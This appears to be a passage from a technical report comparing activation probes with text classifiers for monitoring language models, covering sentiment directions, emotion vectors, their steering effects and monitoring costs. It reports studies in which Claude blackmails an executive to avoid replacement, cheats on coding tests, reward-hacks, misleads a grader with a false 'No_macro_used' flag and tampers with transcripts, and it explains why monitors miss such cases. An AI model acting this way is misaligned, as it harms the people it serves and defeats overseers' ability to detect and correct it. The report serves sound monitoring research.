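Logistic regression was the best method for labelling single tokens, yet patching along its direction flipped less than a third as many answers on natural reviews as patching along the DAS direction. The labelling result comes from GPT2-small and the patching result from Pythia-1.4b, so the two results are not directly comparable. But logistic regression is trained to separate positive and negative activations, whereas DAS is trained to change the model's answer, which is also what the patching test measures.

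Counting flipped answers also exaggerates the gap between DAS and logistic regression, because an answer flips only if the shift is large enough to put the other option ahead. The average shift for DAS was about one and a half times that for logistic regression, but DAS flipped more than three times as many answers.

The drop from 100% to 53.5% suggests that DAS partly overfitted to the template, although that cannot explain its success on natural reviews. Its tendency to push activations outside their usual range is a more serious concern. The simpler methods are useful evidence because they are fitted without using the model's output. They flipped 12% to 17% of answers, compared with 0.6% for a random direction. So Pythia seems to use sentiment along roughly this direction, but the DAS figure may overstate how much.

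Sentiment also affects the answer through other directions. In GPT2-small, Tigges and colleagues patched the components that process the template at the adjective and the verb. Replacing only the part of the activations along the sentiment direction flipped 58.3% of answers, while replacing everything at those positions flipped 97%.

### A good direction to read may be a poor one to push

Sadeghi and Becker studied this difference in Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. They fitted directions for sentiment, using Yelp reviews, and for truthfulness. Instead of comparing two fixed methods, they built a series of directions:

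w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹ (μ₊ − μ₋)

Here μ₊ − μ₋ is the mean difference, Σ describes how activations vary among texts with the same label, I is the identity matrix, and λ is a number the researchers vary. When λ is very large, w points along the mean difference, but as λ gets smaller, w also corrects for variation unrelated to the label.

This correction improves a probe but can make it worse for steering. Suppose an activation has two numbers. Sentiment changes only the first, while the topic of a message raises or lowers both by the same amount. The best probe has weights (1, −1), since subtracting the second number cancels the effect of topic. Steering along (1, −1) would also change the second number, which sentiment doesn't affect.

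The best probes had an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the mean difference. When side effects were equal, steering worked best with directions closer to the mean difference, in all three models and for both concepts. For truthfulness, the best probe had only 21% to 64% of the steering effect of the mean difference. For sentiment, the best probe steered about as well as the mean difference. An intermediate direction steered 27% to 56% better, but this advantage shrank or disappeared when the researchers fitted and steered on matched texts.

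An operator can choose the direction that classifies sentiment most accurately, then run the causal tests on both that direction and the difference between the mean activations for positive and negative text. If shifting activations along the probe's direction has little effect, the model may still use sentiment along a slightly different direction.

### Ablating sentiment

Tigges and colleagues also removed the DAS direction from every token at every layer of Pythia-2.8b. They used film reviews that contained at least one comma and that the model had classified correctly, so its accuracy started at 100%, and it fell to 62% after the removal.

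With two possible answers, guessing would give 50%, so the model started 50 percentage points above chance and lost 38 of them:

(100 − 62) / (100 − 50) = 38 / 50 = 76%

Because the researchers had kept only correct answers, any disturbance to the model could lower the score but not raise it. In the control, ablating random directions changed accuracy by less than 1%, so this was not the main reason for the drop. Without the sentiment direction, the model was still 12 points above chance, so it had some other way to detect sentiment. Ablation may also understate how much a model normally uses a direction, because other components can sometimes compensate.

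### Sentiment stored at punctuation

The researchers then ablated the same direction only at commas. Accuracy fell by 18 points, which is 36% of the 50 points above chance and nearly half of the loss from ablating every token. A comma has no sentiment of its own, and the researchers had not selected reviews for where their commas fell. When they replaced each comma's whole activation with an average one, accuracy fell by 19 points, so most of the information the model used from the commas was sentiment.

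Tigges and colleagues call this summarisation. They traced it in GPT2-small using the film template and found that nine attention heads do most of the processing. Attention heads are the parts of a layer that copy information from earlier tokens to later ones. Some of these heads collect sentiment from the adjective and the verb and store it at the last "movie" in the prompt. Others read it from there and from the original words when the model predicts how the sentence ends.

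Researchers used short stories to measure how much the model relies on the stored copy. In one story, John loves parties and Mark hates them. Both receive an invitation to a gala, and Pythia-2.8b has to predict whether John feels "excited" or "nervous". The researchers swapped in activations from a version of the story with the opposite preferences. Patching the whole phrases about parties, including their commas, reduced the logit difference by 75%. Patching only the two commas reduced it by 37%, about as much as patching only the words before them (38%).

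For these figures, the researchers fixed how strongly each token drew on earlier ones. Otherwise the model might have compensated for the patched commas by drawing more on other tokens. In an ordinary run, it may depend less on the commas than the figures suggest.

The copy stored at the full stop became more important as more text followed it. The researchers added irrelevant sentences about hats and bicycles after each preference, then compared the effect of patching the full stop with that of patching the phrase before it. The ratio of the first effect to the second was 0.29 with no added text, 0.63 with 10 extra tokens, 0.92 with 18 and 1.15 with 22. If larger models do the same, punctuation could be especially important in long support conversations, but these tests used simple stories and a small model.

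This gives operators a reason to keep punctuation when pooling activations, although many text-processing programs remove it. The ends of clauses and sentences are good places to read sentiment because the model uses what it stores there. Summarisation may also explain some of the high emotion scores that Hollowell found on punctuation marks in passages that did express the emotion.

### Erasing and adding tone

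Du and colleagues studied tone with both erasure and steering, but only the steering tests whether the model uses the signal. For the erasure test, they took the stored differences in activations between positive and negative texts, removed the three dimensions that best captured tone or audience, and measured how clearly the remaining differences still reflected each style. Between 46% and 64% of the original signal remained, compared with almost all of it after removing three random dimensions. This shows that the selected dimensions held part of the signal, but the researchers didn't return the edited activations to the model, so the test could not affect what it wrote.

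For the steering test, they added a tone direction a to Llama's activations at layer 20 during generation:

h′ = h + β × RMS(h) × a

RMS(h) is the typical size of the numbers in the activation, and β was 50. They first removed any part of a that lay along the sentiment direction. As reported earlier, GPT-4o chose the steered sentences over the controls 92.8% of the time. The four controls were no steering, a random direction, an unrelated tone and the opposite tone. Claude Sonnet 5 judged the same sentences and chose the steered ones 93.6% of the time.

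The controls make it unlikely that just any strong push would have produced the same result. But this push was very strong. If each activation has 4,096 numbers, as in Llama 3 8B, the push was about 50 / √4,096 = 78% as long as the activation itself. Nearly all the outputs were free of obvious formatting errors, so the model could still write properly, but it may respond differently to such a large push than to the smaller variations in tone in ordinary text.

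### Steering with emotion vectors

Sofroniew and colleagues tested whether emotion vectors influence Claude's choices, starting with its stated preferences. They asked Claude to choose between pairs of activities from a list of 64, which ranged from being trusted with something important to helping to defraud elderly people. From these choices they calculated an Elo score for each activity, the kind of rating used in chess, and then measured emotion scores on each activity's description. Activities with higher "blissful" scores tended to have higher Elo scores (r = 0.71), while those with higher "hostile" scores tended to have lower ones (r = −0.74).

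To test for a causal effect, the researchers steered Claude on the descriptions of half the activities. The "blissful" vector raised the ratings of those activities by an average of 212 points, and the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. On the standard Elo scale, an activity that was chosen half the time against a rival would be chosen about 77% of the time with the "blissful" vector and about 15% with the "hostile" vector.

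Across 35 emotion vectors, the correlation between an emotion's score and Claude's preferences predicted the size and direction of the steering effect (r = 0.85). In this setting, the vectors most informative about preferences also tended to have the largest steering effects. The steering strength was 0.5, or half the average activation length, so the same concern about very large pushes applies.

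The experiments on harmful behaviour used much smaller pushes. In the blackmail test, Claude acts as a company's email assistant and learns that it will soon be replaced and that the executive in charge is having an affair. The researchers used an earlier version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 because the final version recognised the scenario as a test so often that it didn't blackmail anyone.

| Steering | Strength | Blackmail rate |
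|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Towards "desperate" | 0.05 | 72% |
| Away from "desperate" | 0.05 | 0% |
| Towards "calm" | 0.05 | 0% |
| Away from "calm" | 0.05 | 66% |

Pushing the activations in opposite directions had opposite effects, which is hard to explain as general damage to the model. The pushes were also only a twentieth of the average activation length.

In the impossible coding tasks, Claude cheated about 5% of the time when steered away from "desperate" at a strength of −0.1, and about 70% of the time when steered towards it at a strength of 0.1, so 5% is not Claude's normal rate. On one of the seven tasks, Claude cheated 30% of the time without steering. Steering at half the strength raised this to 100% when towards "desperate" and reduced it to 0% when away from it.

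Sofroniew and colleagues say that many representations besides desperation are probably involved in both behaviours. The effects of anger depend on its strength. Blackmail peaked with a small push towards "angry" and declined as the push got stronger. With a strong push, Claude sometimes told the whole company about the affair, which is worse in some ways but left it nothing to threaten the executive with. An alarm based on the assumption that more anger always means more blackmail would be unreliable.

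These experiments also can't show whether the vectors are labelled correctly. If the "desperate" vector represents a lack of options, as Peiris suggests, then steering made Claude act as though it had few options left. The vector would still affect behaviour, but an operator who interpreted the signal as an emotion would misunderstand the cause of that behaviour.

### What a causal test adds to a monitor

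A causal test can show whether the signal contributes to the assistant's replies or merely occurs alongside them. If the shop's assistant runs on an open-weight model, the shop could replay several hundred complaints in three ways: unchanged, with the "angry" direction ablated, and with a random direction ablated. It would then count the credits above $10 in each set. If only the "angry" ablation reduced them, the shop would have good reason to think the signal contributes to the large credits. If neither ablation did, the score might still predict large credits, but only because both tend to occur in the same conversations. That correlation could disappear when the shop changes its products or its instructions to the assistant.

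Causal evidence is also needed if the monitor will trigger a change in the activations. Sofroniew and colleagues suggest that a strong "desperate" or "angry" signal could prompt closer checks, human review or an attempt to calm the model. The first two require only a signal that predicts trouble, but the third works only if the signal affects behaviour. Calming the model can also have side effects. Steering towards "calm", "happy" or "loving" made Claude more likely to agree with users when it shouldn't, which is a problem for an assistant that can issue credits.

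Steering Claude towards "desperate" raised blackmail from 22% to 72%, but this causal effect does not establish how accurate an alarm would be, because that depends on how the score varies without steering. Sofroniew and colleagues examined this variation by running six versions of the blackmail prompt 50 times each. Versions with higher "desperate" scores before the reply tended to produce more blackmail. However, every run of the same prompt has the same activation at that point, so the score could at best identify a risky situation, not which of the 50 replies would contain a threat.

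Abdelwahab and colleagues argue that a probe reads a model's concepts more directly than a prompted language model, which can only infer what the monitored model is "thinking" from its text. This could be an advantage if the monitored model's words are misleading, but their experiments don't demonstrate it. They used a prompted GPT-4o to label their training and test texts, so the probes learned to reproduce a text classifier's judgements. They also did not test whether the concepts affected the model's output.

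A text classifier can be useful for most of the shop's purposes without causal evidence about the assistant. A customer's anger is real even if the assistant ignores it. If the classifier finds most angry customers with few false alarms, the shop can use it to send them to a person who will help. Similarly, the shop can check each credit against the $10 limit without knowing what caused the credit.

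The shop can run a basic causal test using only text. It could write calm and angry versions of the same complaints, with identical facts and requests, and send both to the assistant many times. If the angry versions receive more credits above $10, customers' tone affects the assistant's decisions. The test would not show which activations are involved, but the shop could use the result to rewrite its instructions to the assistant.

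## Interpreting cases where the activations and the text disagree

Suppose the probe gives the assistant's polite reply to the refund complaint a high "desperate" score, while the text classifier labels it neutral. The probe may have detected something that doesn't show in the text, but the operator should first rule out ordinary error, because two imperfect monitors often disagree when nothing is hidden.

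Suppose 100 of 10,000 conversations contain an angry customer. The probe and the classifier each catch 80% of these and wrongly flag 2% of the rest, and their errors are independent.

| Probe | Text classifier | Angry customers | Other customers | Share angry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarmed | Alarmed | 64 | 4 | 94% |
| Alarmed | Quiet | 16 | 194 | 8% |
| Quiet | Alarmed | 16 | 194 | 8% |
| Quiet | Quiet | 4 | 9,508 | 0.04% |

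When only the probe raises an alarm, it is correct only about one time in 13. In practice, the two monitors' errors are rarely independent, because both monitors start from the same text. A calm order for a book about bereavement could set off both, so two alarms are weaker evidence than the table suggests. Both monitors can also miss the same complaint.

### Causes of a disagreement

| Alarm from | Possible cause | Check |
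|---|---|---|
| Probe only | The emotion belongs to someone quoted or discussed | Find the highest-scoring tokens and see whose emotion they describe |
| Probe only | The probe scores this kind of text too high | Score calm messages of the same kind |
| Probe only | The classifier missed an implication | Have a person read the same text with its full context |
| Probe only | Something influences the reply without showing in its wording | Replay the conversation with the direction ablated |
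| Classifier only | The classifier reacted to a quotation or a stock phrase | Replace those words and classify the message again |
| Classifier only | The probe read the wrong tokens or averaged the signal away | Score each sentence separately |
| Classifier only | The probe scores this kind of text too low | Score messages of the same kind that people have labelled angry |
| Classifier only | The emotion lies outside the probe's direction | Try other emotion vectors, or train a probe on similar cases |

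Ablation is the last check to run on a probe-only alarm because it takes the most work and the other explanations are more common. It can show that the signal influenced the reply, but not whether the customer was angry. To find that out, the shop would have to ask the customer or look at what they did next, such as closing their account.

In an ordinary run, a capable reader who sees the whole conversation might predict a hidden influence even if the reply alone gives no clue to it.

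### Steered transcripts with and without visible emotion

The impossible coding tasks provide the clearest examples of an influence that does not appear in the text. In one, Sofroniew and colleagues asked Claude to sum lists of numbers within a time limit. Python's built-in function took about 0.0005 seconds on the longest list, five times the limit. In an unsteered transcript, Claude tried several alternatives, kept the honest solution and said the test might be too strict.

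In one transcript, Claude was steered towards "desperate" and noticed that the test lists mostly went up in equal steps, so a formula could give their sums. Its code checked only ten numbers before applying the formula, and would return a wrong answer without warning if a list broke the pattern later. The prose stayed methodical, and the researchers saw no clear sign of emotion in it.

Steering away from "calm" led to much the same shortcut, but with outbursts such as "WAIT. WAIT WAIT WAIT." Claude asked whether it was "supposed to CHEAT" and celebrated when the tests passed. A text classifier for agitation would probably have flagged this transcript but not the desperate one. A classifier for cheating could have flagged both, because the shortcut is visible in the code, even though the emotion concept that influenced the behaviour is not visible in the desperate transcript.

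The same vector can affect the text differently in different tasks. In the blackmail scenario, steering towards "desperate" made Claude's reasoning frantic, and Claude called a threat "my only chance to survive". Steering away from "nervous" also increased blackmail, but the writing became confident and showed few moral reservations. In that case, a monitor that checked the text for distress would have found less of it as blackmail increased.

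Asking the model how it feels is also an unreliable check. Sofroniew and colleagues asked this while steering the model with emotion vectors at half the average activation length. Under the "angry" vector, the model once replied that it was "functioning properly right now". Yet steering reliably raised the probability of the matching emotion word after "I feel", even when the sampled reply used other words. An operator who sampled many replies, or read the probabilities directly, would have a better chance of detecting the change.

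In all these transcripts, the researchers injected the emotion concept into the activations, so nothing in the prompt accounted for it. In ordinary use, the text available to a classifier could include the cause, such as a deadline or a series of failed tests. The experiments therefore show that text can fail to reveal an influence, but they don't measure how often this happens without steering.

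### A professional email from an unsteered model

One unsteered transcript, which is closer to ordinary use, shows the earlier version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 deciding to blackmail Kyle, the executive about to restrict its access. The "desperate" score was low during the instructions and the first company emails, then rose sharply on a message in which Kyle begged a colleague to keep his affair private. An operator who saw only the peak might have attributed Kyle's desperation to the assistant.

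The score rose again as the assistant worked out that the restrictions would start in seven minutes, and it was high when the assistant decided to threaten him. The assistant then wrote a polite, deniable email in which it mentioned "sensitive personal information" and suggested discussing "alternative approaches". A tone classifier given only the email might have labelled it professional.

The assistant was much less guarded in its private reasoning, where it referred to "the urgency and the stakes" and stated its plan to use the affair. A text classifier that received this reasoning would have had plenty of evidence. Much of this disagreement therefore comes from how much text the classifier receives. Even without the reasoning, a reader who knew about the affair and the deadline could recognise the email as a threat.

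The activations and the text also disagree in less dramatic cases. During a long coding session, Claude wrote matter-of-factly that it had used 501,000 tokens and needed "to be efficient", but the "desperate" score rose and the "happy" score fell. In another transcript, the "frustrated" vector responded when a program added numbers to a list without the required full stops, although Claude described the problem neutrally.

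The researchers found the first of these two cases by searching more than 6,000 evaluation transcripts and reading the 50 with the highest average score for each probe. This method finds striking examples but doesn't show how common they are. It's also unclear whether the activations behind the "desperate" score affected the coding session or only reflected that Claude was running out of tokens.

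### Reading an emotion that a speaker hides

A probe for concealed emotion would be the obvious tool for these disagreements. Sofroniew and colleagues trained a probe to find lasting emotional states. It was 76.0% accurate on dialogues in which a character hid one of 15 emotions, and 71.3% accurate on openly expressed emotions.

This result is less impressive than it sounds, because a preamble to each dialogue described what the character really felt, and the model could use that description when processing the character's words. The probe may therefore have recovered an emotion already stated in the text, which a text classifier given the same preamble could also have detected. Customers don't supply such a preamble, and the probe gave incoherent results on ordinary documents. Both are reasons not to use it to detect hidden feelings.

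### Deflected emotion

The same work did find a more coherent signal, which the researchers call emotion deflection. It represents an emotion that the situation implies but the speaker does not express. In one training dialogue, Cameron has lost a promotion to a less experienced colleague and needs the money for medical bills. When asked about the promotion, Cameron calmly says that the colleague will do well.

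The researchers generated 100 dialogues for each of 210 pairs of emotions, one hidden and one displayed. They built a vector for each hidden emotion from the speaker's turns, using the same method as for the story-based vectors. The "anger deflection" vector responded to phrases such as "I am not angry" and "it's okay" in situations where anger would be natural.

Steering showed how deflection differs from the absence of an emotion. In one prompt, David has just lost his grandmother and a friend offers to help. When the researchers steered towards sadness deflection, David's reply began "I'm fine. I just need to be alone." When they steered away from the ordinary "sad" vector, he was "really excited".

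The deflection vectors had very low cosine similarity with the ordinary vectors for the same emotions, so an "angry" probe could stay quiet when anger deflection was high. They did overlap with vectors for the emotions that speakers displayed instead, such as "docile" in the case of anger. After the researchers removed everything along the main directions of the ordinary emotion vectors, about 80% of each deflection vector's length remained. By Pythagoras, the removed part had a length of

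√(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6

relative to the original vector. The overlap was thus considerable, although the remainder still responded to unexpressed emotion.

When users insulted the assistant, it replied calmly, and the anger deflection score rose on its replies while the ordinary "angry" score did not. When users described an injustice to someone else, the assistant openly disapproved and the deflection score stayed low. The deflection score also rose while the assistant wrote the polite blackmail email. But steering with deflection vectors had little or no effect on blackmail rates, which is evidence against interpreting the signal as suppressed anger that drives the behaviour.

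The anger deflection vector might help the shop interpret a message like "It's fine, really" from a customer after a third failed delivery. The shop would need to test it on its own messages because the deflection vectors sometimes respond for unexplained reasons. Some became more active on strongly positive prompts, and "desperate deflection" responded to word puzzles and programming problems with many constraints. A customer's message about fitting three deliveries around a work schedule could conceivably trigger it too.

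### Emotion probes and self-reports

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview compares probes with text on a larger set of unsteered replies. Anthropic asked the model 450 questions about its circumstances, such as how it felt about the conversation ending. It measured emotion concepts with probes and had a language model judge the emotion each reply expressed.

The two measures agreed only moderately, with correlations of 0.46 for valence, 0.45 for concepts related to depression and 0.18 for calm. Squaring these correlations shows that a straight-line relationship with one measure accounts for 21% of the variation in the other for valence, and 3% for calm. The replies may have varied little in emotion because the questions were all on similar subjects, which would lower the correlations. Still, with agreement this weak, an operator should expect many replies to rank high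 on one measure but not on the other.

In some replies, only the probes detected elevated negative emotion. In one example, the model was asked about metaphysical uncertainty and described "something that functions like resistance", adding, "Not distress exactly". The judge scored the expressed emotion at 1.2 out of 10, while the depression probe's score was two standard deviations above its mean. If the probe's scores followed a bell curve, about 10 of the 450 replies would score at least that high anyway.

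Anthropic found that these disagreements mostly involved replies that described an emotion without expressing it. The company also looked for signs of concealment using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into many separate features. Features for fake smiles and hidden struggles were active, but they clustered around phrases in which the model was discussing "performing contentment", so they seemed to reflect the literal subject of the text. This is the same error as flagging the order for a book about bereavement, and it shows that two internal tools can agree because both are responding to the subject of the text.

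A model's choices between tasks can serve as another kind of self-report. Across four Claude models, preferred tasks tended to have higher arousal scores, with correlations of 0.35 to 0.43, while correlations with valence ranged from −0.14 to 0.22. For one model, "alarmed" was among the three emotion concepts most strongly associated with preferred tasks. Anthropic suggests that many preferred tasks involve hard problems or people in difficulty, so a negative score doesn't imply that the model would rather avoid the task.

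The framing of a question can affect the model's activations as well as its words. When Anthropic rephrased 90 of the questions positively, valence rose in one example while the model read the question, but emotion scores just before the replies barely changed. *Fable and Mythos*, by the blogger thezvi, describes a larger effect in a later model, Mythos 5. Probes showed more joy and tranquillity, and less sadness and fear, when a question began by introducing an interview from Anthropic's model welfare team. Scores are safest to compare when the prompts have the same opening.

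In 83% of a separate set of interviews, Mythos Preview's answers included the concern that training had made its self-reports unreliable. In *Claude Opus 5*, thezvi reports that Opus 5 described its own reports as unreliable 97% of the time. These warnings are also self-reports, so they cannot establish whether the probe or the model's description is closer to the truth.

Anthropic also describes sessions in which users noticed, but its text-based monitors missed, that some copies of Mythos Preview gave up on a task, said it was too difficult and refused to continue. The monitors classified emotional tone, which a plainly worded refusal may not change. A text classifier for refusals would address this more directly than a probe for emotion.

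### Translating activations into words

A second reading of the same activations can help explain a disagreement. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one language model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. Training reduced the error

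‖h − ĥ‖²

where h is the original activation and ĥ is the rebuilt one. A description should therefore contain information about the activation, even though nobody specified in advance what to look for. The researchers studied several behaviours, but not sentiment.

Their main comparison with text concerns whether Claude Opus 4.6 recognises that it is being tested. For each transcript, they took the activations at 50 random tokens of the responses and counted the transcript as test-aware if the description of any of these activations mentioned an evaluation. In 10 of 16 evaluations, more than 5% of transcripts were test-aware by this measure. In seven of those 10, the model never mentioned a test in its own words.

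The researchers estimated the false alarm rate on 50 real coding sessions, and the method flagged two. Both were about designing evaluations, so the topic again explained the alarm. Because the sample was so small, the true rate could be as high as about 14%, which makes results just above 5% hard to interpret. Experiments that changed the conditions gave stronger support. Steering the model towards or away from test awareness moved the measure in the expected direction, and more realistic prompts tended to lower it.

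In the blackmail evaluation, the disagreement went the other way: the model's text mentioned a test more often than the descriptions did. One reason is that 50 random tokens can easily miss a short remark. If the remark takes up 20 of 3,000 tokens, the chance of missing it completely is

(1 − 20/3,000)⁵⁰ ≈ 72%

However, even the descriptions of tokens next to such remarks did not mention a test, so sampling doesn't explain everything. The lack of a signal from an internal monitor is a poor reason to dismiss what a model has plainly written.

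Another case shows how a description can add to the text. Mythos Preview was instructed not to use macros (stored sequences of commands) in a training task, but it used one and set a variable called "No_macro_used" to true. The descriptions presented this as a trick to mislead whatever was grading the task, though the model never wrote that this was its purpose. A text monitor could have found the false statement by checking the script, but not this explanation for it.

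In the other case, a user asked Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a code execution tool, which the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions referred to deception only at the token where the model gave its answer, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive. A separate analysis of how information flowed through the model supported this conclusion. The model had worked out 491 before using the tool, and that earlier answer influenced its response more than the tool's result did.

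The descriptions often contain false details, such as references to text that isn't in the conversation. Broad themes are more reliable, especially when they recur across several tokens. If the shop used this method to examine a high "desperate" score, repeated references to a deadline would be worth investigating, but a single mention of a desperate customer would be weak evidence.

### Reward hacking that text monitors miss

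*Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, compares probes with language models that monitor written reasoning. Reward hacking means satisfying the measure of success without doing the intended task, as Claude did with its formula for the sums. Goodfire found reward hacking in 50% to 96% of runs across three open models and three sets of agent tasks. Its researchers report that their probes caught cases the text monitors missed.

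This is direct evidence from unsteered models that a probe can catch cases a text monitor misses. To judge which is better overall, an operator would also need to know how many cases only the text monitor caught and how many honest runs each one flagged. Because reward hacking was so common in these tests, a much larger share of the probe's flags could be false alarms in settings where it is rare.

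Text monitors can also fail when a model has tampered with its own transcript, because the altered text may contain nothing to detect. Goodfire points out that some of the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026 tried to do this. An operator who finds that the activations and the text disagree should therefore check that the transcript is complete.

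The probe's signal needs the same checks as an emotion vector. Goodfire found a direction for reward hacking by comparing average activations on simple synthetic code examples, then looked for internet passages that activated it strongly. One passage described manufacturers that design computers to do well on speed tests instead of in normal use. Another described an image-processing system that hid information in its output to cheat at its task. These passages suggest that the direction represents cheating as a concept, but the model was only reading about cheating by others. A user who asks an assistant to explain how companies game speed tests might therefore set off the probe even though the assistant is doing nothing wrong.

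## Working out the cost and combining the two monitors

A text classifier that outperforms the probe may still take too much compute to run on every conversation. The probe takes almost none, but it may raise more alarms than the staff can read. An operator can ease both problems by running the probe on every conversation and the classifier only on those the probe flags. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much compute each monitor needs. Most published measurements come from monitors for harmful or high-stakes text, but they are a fair guide for sentiment because the compute a monitor needs barely depends on what it detects.

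### Operations per token

In Llama 3.3 70B, the model that McKenzie and colleagues monitored, each activation has 8,192 numbers. A linear probe does one multiplication and one addition for each, so scoring one token takes

2 × 8,192 ≈ 16,000 operations

A language model uses each of its parameters about once per token, for one multiplication and one addition. A separate classifier with 8 billion parameters therefore needs

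2 × 8 billion = 16 billion operations

The ratio is about a million, which is the saving of six orders of magnitude that McKenzie and colleagues report. Their full formula includes a term for relating each token to earlier ones. This term grows with the length of the text, but for the 8-billion-parameter model it adds only about 7% at 4,000 tokens.

The ratio makes the saving look larger than it is, because the operator also has to pay for the assistant. The same rule gives these approximate figures:

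| Component | Operations per token | Share of the assistant's cost |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant, 70 billion parameters | 140 billion | 100% |
| Classifier, 8 billion parameters | 16 billion | 11% |
| RoBERTa, 355 million parameters | 0.7 billion | 0.5% |
| Linear probe | 16,000 | 0.00001% |

Replacing the 8-billion-parameter classifier with a probe would cut the total cost by about 10%, while replacing RoBERTa would cut it by about 0.5%.

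These figures assume that the classifier reads each token once. If it rereads the whole conversation after every message, it processes 55 messages' worth of text instead of 10 in a conversation of ten equally long messages, unless the software reuses its earlier computation. A probe avoids this rereading because the assistant has already processed the earlier messages.

The probe's figure depends on a bigger assumption, that the activations are free. If the shop had to run the 70-billion-parameter model only to obtain them, the probe would cost almost nine times as much as the 8-billion-parameter classifier.

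An operator with access to the assistant's weights also has an option between a probe and a separate model. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues (2025) retrained only the last layer of a Claude model to detect requests about biological weapons, and reused the model's computation up to that point. This worked about as well as a separate classifier that used 25% as much compute as the main model. They put the retrained layer's compute at 4.25% of the main model's, an illustrative figure because Anthropic keeps the model's design confidential. Their best linear probes did better than a separate classifier that used 2% and worse than one that used 9%. A probe that averaged over all tokens did worse than the smallest classifier, which used 0.6%.

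### Measured time and memory

Counting operations leaves out the time a computer spends moving data and starting each step. Meyoyan and Del Corro measured the whole process on 2,000 prompts from ToxicChat, with Llama 3.2 3B as the assistant. They limited prompts to 512 tokens, ran them one at a time and had the assistant generate a single token. The guard models ran before the assistant, so the rows for guard models cover both models.

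| Setup | Time per prompt | Added time | Peak GPU memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant alone | 26.43 ms | – | 6.5 GB |
| With pooling probe | 29.66 ms | 3.23 ms | 6.5 GB |
| With scoring-attention probe | 30.90 ms | 4.47 ms | 6.7 GB |
| With self-attention probe | 40.27 ms | 13.84 ms | 7.0 GB |
| With ToxicChat-T5 (780 million parameters) | 88.33 ms | 61.90 ms | 8.0 GB |
| With WildGuard (7 billion) | 100.32 ms | 73.89 ms | 21.1 GB |
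| With Llama Guard 3 (8 billion) | 123.21 ms | 96.78 ms | 22.8 GB |

The pooling probe added 12% to the time, far more than its share of the arithmetic. It reads every token at every layer, and handling all those activations probably takes longer than the calculation itself. The percentage would be smaller in ordinary use, because real replies are much longer and a probe on the prompt runs only once.

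The test puts the guard models at a disadvantage because the assistant has to wait for them. As Cunningham, Peng and colleagues point out, a separate classifier can run at the same time as the assistant, so it need not delay the first word of the reply. If the shop only wants to send angry customers to a manager later that day, a delay of 97 milliseconds doesn't matter. The extra 16 GB of memory for Llama Guard 3 may matter more, since it could force the shop to rent a second or larger GPU.

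A guard model also uses a lot of compute for sentiment. On the short film-review sentences of SST-2, Di Palma and colleagues measured 8.35 milliseconds and 692 MB for RoBERTa, and 22.03 milliseconds and 845 MB for DeBERTa. These times are not comparable with those in the table because the texts were much shorter. Even if a support conversation took RoBERTa ten times as long as one of these sentences, 100,000 conversations would need only about 2.3 hours on one GPU. Saving compute is therefore a weak reason for a shop to build a probe to count complaints.

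Di Palma and colleagues also turned their Llama probes into standalone classifiers by discarding every layer after the one the probe reads. The shortened 8-billion-parameter model took 5.31 milliseconds per SST-2 sentence and used 3.2 GB of memory, compared with 37.73 milliseconds and 15.4 GB for the full model. It was faster than RoBERTa and more accurate on that dataset, but used more memory. In practice, the shortened model is a text classifier, because it can label text from any source. It cannot show what shaped the assistant's reply, because its activations come from a different model.

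### Getting the activations

Companies that use a closed model through another company's service usually receive only text, so they can't attach a probe to the model. Running the assistant on an open model removes that restriction, but the serving software may still not expose the internal states that a probe reads. According to *vLLM Hook v1* (2026), this is true of the standard version of vLLM, a popular program for running open models efficiently. The paper presents a plug-in that provides access.

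The software used to copy activations out of the GPU can slow the assistant far more than the probe's arithmetic does. *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference* (2026) measured the delay from copying the activations at every layer. With the vLLM plug-in, the first token took 10 to 15 times as long, even at one request per second. The paper's own library added less than 10% to the time per token at up to 16 requests per second. A probe that reads one layer needs a small fraction of this data, so an operator should copy that layer alone or run the probe on the GPU.

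*Undercurrent* (2026) tested probes inside a running system and found no measurable slowdown. Throughput with probes stayed within 7% of throughput without them, which had a standard deviation of 5%. A simple probe took about 24 microseconds per activation and a small neural network about 160, or 12 and 80 milliseconds for a reply of 500 tokens. However, a slow probe can make the assistant wait. When the test used one that took 100 milliseconds per activation, throughput fell by 53%. Letting the probe skip activations when it falls behind prevents this delay, but the skipped ones may include the customer's outburst.

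### Keeping a probe working after a model update

A probe's weights are fitted to one version of one model. When the shop replaces the assistant with a newer version, the same message produces different activations. This doesn't affect a text classifier for customers' messages, but one for the assistant's replies must be checked again because the assistant's style may have changed.

*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* tested what happens if the operator doesn't retrain the probe when the model is replaced by a successor. The study trained probes for unsafe requests on four base models and applied them to eight successors, four trained to reason and four trained to chat. The direction separating safe from unsafe prompts rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, but AUROC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027 on XSTest and by −0.015 to +0.053 on OR-Bench.

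This is less surprising given that when a direction rotates by an angle θ, the old probe still captures cos θ of the separation between the groups. A 30-degree rotation leaves 87% of the separation, which under simple assumptions would lower an AUROC of 0.90 to about 0.87. The probes on the reasoning models kept 88% to 98%, more than expected from the angles. Part of the rotation may have been in directions the probes don't measure.

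A probe's alarm rate can change even if it keeps its ranking of prompts. At the default threshold, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless but alarming prompts on the base models, and 38% to 68% on the reasoning models. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) set thresholds for a 1% false positive rate on harmless prompts, then measured the rate again after 16 public model updates, two of which they tested on a second dataset. The rate at least doubled in 10 of the 18 tests and fell by at least half in one. In the worst case it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, yet AUROC changed by no more than 0.0058 in any test.

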